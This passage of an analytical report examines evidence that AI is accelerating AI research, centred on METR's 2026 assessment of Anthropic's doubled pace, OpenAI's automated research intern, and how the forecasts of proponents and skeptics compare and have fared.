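Anthropic was more cautious about the overall pace. In August it publicly acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low, but it also thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested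 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Anthropic still did not claim to have shown a sustained doubling. The card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7.

#### METR's reviews of the risk reports

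These numbers matter to Anthropic's safety policy because a company whose research suddenly speeds up could develop AI with dangerous abilities before it has prepared for them. Anthropic publishes risk reports on this question, and METR has reviewed two of them.

The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument for it. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before full automation. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that came out after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations.

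The August report covered the models Anthropic had by 15 July. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra has since gone further, saying in remarks quoted by thezvi that it looks to her as if Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

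### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on the pace of research inside a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, measures of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

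METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At the earlier pace, the past year's gains would have taken about two years.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 on the Haiku card because of unreleased models, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes three of these, known as Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training finished between July and October. METR put released and unreleased models on the same timeline by dating each from when most Anthropic employees could use it. From public models alone, thezvi points out, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. The later models make that argument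 harder to defend.

METR based its overall judgement on the index, the interviews and evidence it could not publish. Most staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This range reflects their judgement and is separate from the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which describes only the index scores.

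The result is not what METR would have expected. In a summary that *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch) gives in German, METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because returns diminish and progress depends on scaling up computing power. Some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast to overcome both.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

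METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all the research. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so that help would have multiplied it by about 1.7. If the pace rose instead to 1.3 or 3, the ends of METR's range, the same calculation gives factors of about 1.2 and 2.1. So even if the pace of research has doubled, the last year's increase in AI help may not have doubled it by itself. The total effect of AI may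 be somewhat larger, because staff already had coding assistants in the earlier period.

Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. If effective research effort really had risen 12-fold, a doubled pace would imply a λ of about 0.28. That would mean the extra effort produced surprisingly little progress, as it would if people were mostly waiting for experiments. More likely, the 12 is an overestimate.

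AI mostly assists researchers. METR found that it cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data, or computing power for training or experiments would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

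### Reasons to doubt the doubling

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the data. The confidence interval covers uncertainty about each model's score, but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost nothing had changed, to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

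Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) also reports that the estimate for Anthropic fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer in the analysis. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the recent rise looks steeper than it was and the doubling is partly an illusion. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case comparing them on benchmarks understates its progress.

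The starting point could also mislead because, as METR acknowledges, Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the best models in the industry gain 14 points a year on a capability index, a company that starts 14 points behind them and catches up within a year gains 28 points, twice the industry's rate, although the industry hasn't accelerated. The frontier on Epoch's public index has risen at a steady pace since September 2024, which is consistent with this explanation. But that index leaves out unreleased models, and a company that had merely caught up should then slow down. The scores of Anthropic's newest internal models suggest that Anthropic hasn't slowed down so far.

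Another doubt is that the index includes only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's own warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, which makes differences between its best models harder to measure.

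METR also lists reasons the estimate might be too low. Some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice. The pace could rise again if AI takes over more of the research. A year of data is too short to distinguish a single shift to a higher steady rate from self-sustaining acceleration.

#### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

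Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could say where it had relied on the removed material but not what the material showed, and it acknowledges that readers have to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

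Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would show other laboratories how to go faster. He also said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

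His argument is reasonable for technical methods. It is weaker for summary numbers, such as how much algorithms have improved in a year, since they give little information about how to improve the algorithms. Brinsa worries more about the delay than about the speed-up itself. A company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one while the public still judges the company by its last release, so outsiders may learn about an acceleration only after it has changed what the company can do.

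METR is mostly independent of Anthropic. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. METR also notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions. None of this suggests that the estimate is wrong, and METR's willingness to publish a range as wide as 1.1 to 2.9 counts in its favour. But nobody outside can repeat the analysis, so the doubling is better treated as an expert judgement than as a measurement.

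### OpenAI's fifteen minutes

In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. But when OpenAI tested its agents on real research tasks without human help, they reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes.

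The two claims are compatible because agents do much better with human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, a September 2026 article by Help Net Security, reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. An agent that misreads a plot in the first hour may waste the next five, while a colleague who glances at the plot can correct the mistake in a minute. The word "intern" is fair, since interns also need someone to check on them, but an agent with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes is far from being a researcher who can be left alone for a week.

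Fifteen minutes is also far below METR's horizons. The success rate can't explain the gap, because METR's 80% horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times as long. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of it. METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs, while a real research task may depend on a conversation from last month or on a colleague's unwritten standard for a good result.

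How tasks are timed may matter too, because METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know the code, the same task would have a much shorter measured length, even with no difference in what the agent can do. For example, a task that takes a newcomer three hours might take an insider 45 minutes. The models also differ, so the two horizons can't be compared directly. But the 15-minute figure comes from the kind of work that a self-improvement loop needs, so it is the better guide to how much of that work agents can do unsupervised.

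Agents that can reliably complete only short tasks on their own can still double a researcher's pace, because she can correct their work. Suppose she spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on four-hour tasks, and an agent can finish each one with half an hour of her corrections. Those 24 hours shrink to 3, so her week's work takes 19 hours and she works 2.1 times as fast, even if the agent would have failed every one of those tasks unaided. This fits METR's finding at Anthropic that assistance accounts for most of the gain. Doubling the pace of a whole laboratory requires more than doubling its researchers' speed, however, because they still have to wait for experiments.

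How far the loop can go depends partly on how much human help AI agents need. In the growth model, research effort rises with the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. But if each agent needs half an hour of a person's attention for every four hours of work, one person can direct at most eight at once, even if the chips could run more. The company can then speed up further only by hiring people or by reducing the attention each agent needs. OpenAI's unaided success rates measure the attention agents need more directly than the amount of code they write does.

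## What proponents and skeptics expect, and how their past forecasts fared

Forecasts of when AI research will stop needing human attention range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Forecasters disagree about the evidence, but they are also often predicting different things.

### The current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This requires less than full automation. For example, if a company produces 10 units of research a month with people and AI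 together, 4 with AI alone and 3 with people alone, it has reached the milestone but would still lose 60% of its output by firing its researchers.

The blogger thezvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that timelines should be shorter, but puts the chance of this milestone in 2027 somewhat below 50%. OpenAI has a target, rather than a forecast, of an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" toward it. Jack Clark's forecast, which The Decoder reported in May, is for full automation.

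The slowest numerical forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel including AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. FRI published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
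| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| thezvi | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor unaided | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| FRI experts | Apr–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
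| FRI superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if before 2100 |

Different definitions explain some of the spread in forecasts, but not the gap between the AI Futures Project and FRI. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is about as demanding as FRI's definition or more so. Yet it gives such AI about an even chance of arriving before 2028, while FRI's median expert gives AGI an even chance by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. That expert puts the chance of arrival before 2100 at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%.

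Other prominent people give looser forecasts or none. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", but he gave no date for its completion. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in the filing for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic would meet the threshold if progress reached twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI was plausibly the cause.

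On the other side, Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away, and Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In September, LeCun told the French publication Alliancy that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, and Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, but neither statement has a deadline.

### Revisions after METR's assessment

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled led several forecasters to change their predictions within days. Eli Lifland moved his median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and has called for a pause.

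The AI Futures group had already changed its dates in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an easier milestone, the "automated coder", from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed for an automated coder from three years to one.

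That requirement is little more than a guess. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. They subtract one from the speed-up and estimate how often the result doubles, so a speed-up of 3 would become 5 after one doubling, then 9, then 17.

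For the November update, the group used several methods:

- The trend in "research taste", a system's skill at choosing what to try, gives July or September 2027.
- The trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated gives late 2027.
- Employees' estimates of their own productivity give mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

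The agreement between these dates is less impressive than it seems, because most of the methods depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. Benjamin Todd's separate extrapolation, which thezvi quotes, also points to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but it uses Anthropic's data too.

The group's model had also failed to predict the result. Even in its most aggressive version, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November 2026 was below 4%. Someone who starts at 4% should move to 50% only if the new evidence is 24 times as likely with such a speed-up as without it. METR's alternative analyses ranged from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so the evidence is probably not that strong by itself. But the 4% may have been too low, and the group mostly looks for the error in its model. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher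 Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3.

Skeptics offer another explanation for the acceleration. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not every other input. FRI surveyed its panel months before the assessment, so its figures don't show whether the assessment would have changed the panel's mind.

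### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society for AI researchers, surveyed the field for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered a question about "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI, 76% thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The Decoder reports that the survey had 475 participants, but the 76% may represent far fewer people. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31%, about 147 people, answered those on AI with a physical body. If the 76% came from that many answers, random sampling error alone would be about seven percentage points either way. People who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have had stronger views than those who didn't.

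The survey's wording does not clearly match either of two readings of "deep learning alone". "Scaling up" suggests scale only, but "current AI approaches" could include the reinforcement learning and tools that laboratories were already using. A researcher who expected today's methods to need one modest extension could have answered "unlikely" and still count as a proponent as this report uses the term. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that scaling up language models will not be enough, but that claim is narrower than the one in the survey.

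The survey didn't test the learned-core reading directly. More than 60% of respondents saw a need for symbolic methods, according to The Decoder, but a language model with a proof checker might meet that need.

Even if the 76% are right, AI might still reach AGI if current systems can discover what they lack. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the sufficiency of scaling "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". It also describes a stronger skeptical position, that current systems can't invent the designs that would succeed. Proponents of recursive self-improvement need to refute only this stronger position, which the survey didn't cover.

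### How the skeptics' forecasts fared

Grading both sides fairly means comparing what each forecaster said, and by when, with what happened.

Marcus's 2022 title, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, was wrong as a forecast of performance. GPT-4 appeared a year later, and the top score on Epoch's index has risen by about 41 points since then. His narrower criticism of relying on scaling alone is harder to judge because laboratories stopped doing so.

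Marcus's forecast about GPT-5 did better. For 2024, he predicted no massive advance, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025 and which disappointed many users. But he was mostly wrong about the pace of progress. OpenAI released the much stronger o1 in 2024, and GPT-5 scored about 8 points above it on Epoch's index eight months later, which is only slightly below the usual pace.

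#### Marcus's bets

In 2022 Marcus also offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach AGI by the end of 2029, but Musk did not accept. Marcus does have a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a non-expert's description, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Another is converting published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI systems now often do with their own proofs. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with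 a Lean proof that Anthropic has since shortened from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If mathematicians confirm that the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, Marcus would find it hard to argue that a Nobel-calibre discovery is out of reach.

But two of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book and an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and thezvi thinks AI is still remarkably bad at writing. If AI fails at both, it has to complete all the other eight for Brundage to win. Marcus therefore has a good chance of winning, even though AI has advanced much faster than his 2022 title suggested.

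#### LeCun and the expert panels

In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that no model trained on text, however large, would ever learn that pushing a table also moves an object on it. He reasoned that no text explains anything so obvious. Later language models answered such questions easily, so his prediction about performance failed. In January 2025 he predicted that something else would replace the language-model paradigm in three to five years, which means January 2028 at the earliest.

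Forecasting panels and specialists have also underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament, FRI asked for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it 2.3% and experts 8.6%, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. When Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao expected its hardest problems to remain beyond AI for several years at least. Within two years, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of an even harder set. FRI wrote in 2026 that recent results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. This is some evidence against the panel's date of 2050, but AI can beat forecasts on tests for years and still fail at some ordinary jobs.

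### How the proponents' forecasts fared

In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. That October he claimed that the 90% forecast had come true inside Anthropic. The company later reported that AI wrote more than 80% of its merged code in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with his claim unless the two figures count code differently. By the later figure, his forecast did not come true on time even at the company most likely to fulfil it. But Anthropic puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits, so anyone who expected little change was much further off.

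Fortune reported in March 2025 that Amodei had also said AGI "could come as early as 2026". By late November 2026, no company had shown a system that met this report's definition of AGI, but the word "could" makes the statement almost impossible to refute.

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and declared success on 6 September. OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself, so this is weaker evidence than passing a test that someone else had set.

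#### *AI 2027*

How well *AI 2027* has fared depends on the measure. In early 2026, its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as predicted. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario, if METR's estimate is right. The same month, Naam found that the scenario overestimated the length of the tasks that agents can do in real research by a factor of more than 100.

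All three results can be true. Naam compares the scenario's benchmark-style tasks with ordinary work inside OpenAI and Google, and he acknowledges that the authors warned of a gap between the two. They seem to have overestimated how long agents could work alone and perhaps underestimated how much AI could speed up research despite that limit. This fits the evidence that most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI assistance.

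Their changing dates are another reason for caution. They published a scenario for 2027, postponed their estimates by years, and then returned to 2027. Revising a forecast when evidence arrives is good practice, but a median that can move by three years in three months is a poor basis for precise plans.

### Performance and mechanism

Most of the skeptics' failed forecasts were about what models would be able to do, while their central claims are about how models do it. LeCun's table example was meant to show that text-trained models have no working knowledge of the physical world. One correct answer can't settle whether a model has such knowledge, because it may have learned only what people usually write about tables. Harder tests can help, such as asking a robot to clear an unfamiliar table. But if a supposed defect never affects performance on any task, it doesn't matter for the claim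 that AI will do most intellectual work.

Proponents, too, make claims about mechanism when they say that AI is causing Anthropic's models to improve faster and that the effect will compound. The faster improvement itself is a claim about performance. Further gains on the index won't establish either claim about mechanism, but trials like those that Cunningham and colleagues propose could.

### What would change their minds

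Marcus has set unusually clear conditions by betting on a list of tasks. Naam argues that forecasters should now rely on records of real work, so he would be most persuaded by agents regularly completing long research tasks unaided. He also wants Anthropic to publish data as detailed as OpenAI's. LeCun's deadline provides a rough test of his view, since he would be wrong if language models were still the core of leading AI systems in January 2030.

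The AI Futures group has revised its forecasts mainly in response to evidence of how much AI speeds up engineering and research. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That condition would not be met if the pace stayed at about twice the old rate throughout 2027. Assuming no slowdown, thezvi would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

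Clark gives about a 60% chance that an AI will build its successor unaided by the end of 2028. Suppose a skeptic gives 5%. If it happens, the result favours Clark by 60 to 5, or 12 to 1, but if it doesn't, the result favours the skeptic by only 95 to 40, or about 2.4 to 1. Because the evidence will be much weaker if it doesn't happen by then, checking intermediate results in 2027 is more useful than waiting for the final date.

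### Where the predictions for 2027 and 2028 conflict

Proponents and skeptics disagree most clearly about how long agents can work reliably on a laboratory's own research. After allowing for ambiguous tasks and broken tools, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. If OpenAI's figure doubled every four months, it would reach an eight-hour day around June 2028 and a 40-hour week around March 2029. To reach 40 hours by the end of 2027, it would have to double every two months. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 implies roughly that pace, but Naam finds that the figure has grown far more slowly than such forecasts predict.

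Success rates on longer tasks look better for proponents. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. If the odds of success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks kept multiplying at the same rate, agents would complete about 87% of them by the end of 2027. A rate still near 50% then would be a serious setback for forecasts of fast progress.

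Costs also matter, because agents may succeed more often simply by using more computing power. At OpenAI, researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. At that rate, spending would reach $600,000 per researcher over 250 working days. Success rates also vary by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. The average could therefore rise just because researchers gave agents more of the easy tasks.

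Proponents and skeptics also disagree about research judgement. Besides failing to design useful evaluations for METR, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the shadow evaluations, was not surprised. The AI Futures group, however, extrapolates research taste to a superhuman AI researcher by about September 2027. If METR repeats the design exercise at the end of that year and still finds nothing useful, the extrapolation will have failed, even if models have become much better at coding.

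Epoch's index can be used to test whether progress across the whole frontier is accelerating. If scores keep rising from GPT-6 Astra's 167 at the recent rate of 14 points a year, the best public model will score about 186 at the end of 2027 and 200 at the end of 2028. At twice that rate, the scores would be about 204 and 232. If progress slows, as Ord expects, the scores will be below 186 and 200. Unreleased models could complicate the comparison, and so could tests that become too easy to separate the best models.

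Revenue is easier for outsiders to follow but can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold early in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so as Anthropic's share rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. This effect will fade once Anthropic earns most of the revenue, and whether its growth stays near tenfold will then be a better test for proponents and skeptics.

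A deliberate slowdown would make many of these forecasts impossible to grade. OpenAI paused training in 2026, and Amodei has continued to argue for limiting the pace, most recently in an essay that thezvi describes in *AI #197*. If laboratories slow down in 2027, the main condition of the AI Futures group's forecast will no longer hold, so the forecast will be void rather than wrong. Forecasters could prevent a dispute by agreeing beforehand how long a pause, at how many companies, would count as a slowdown.
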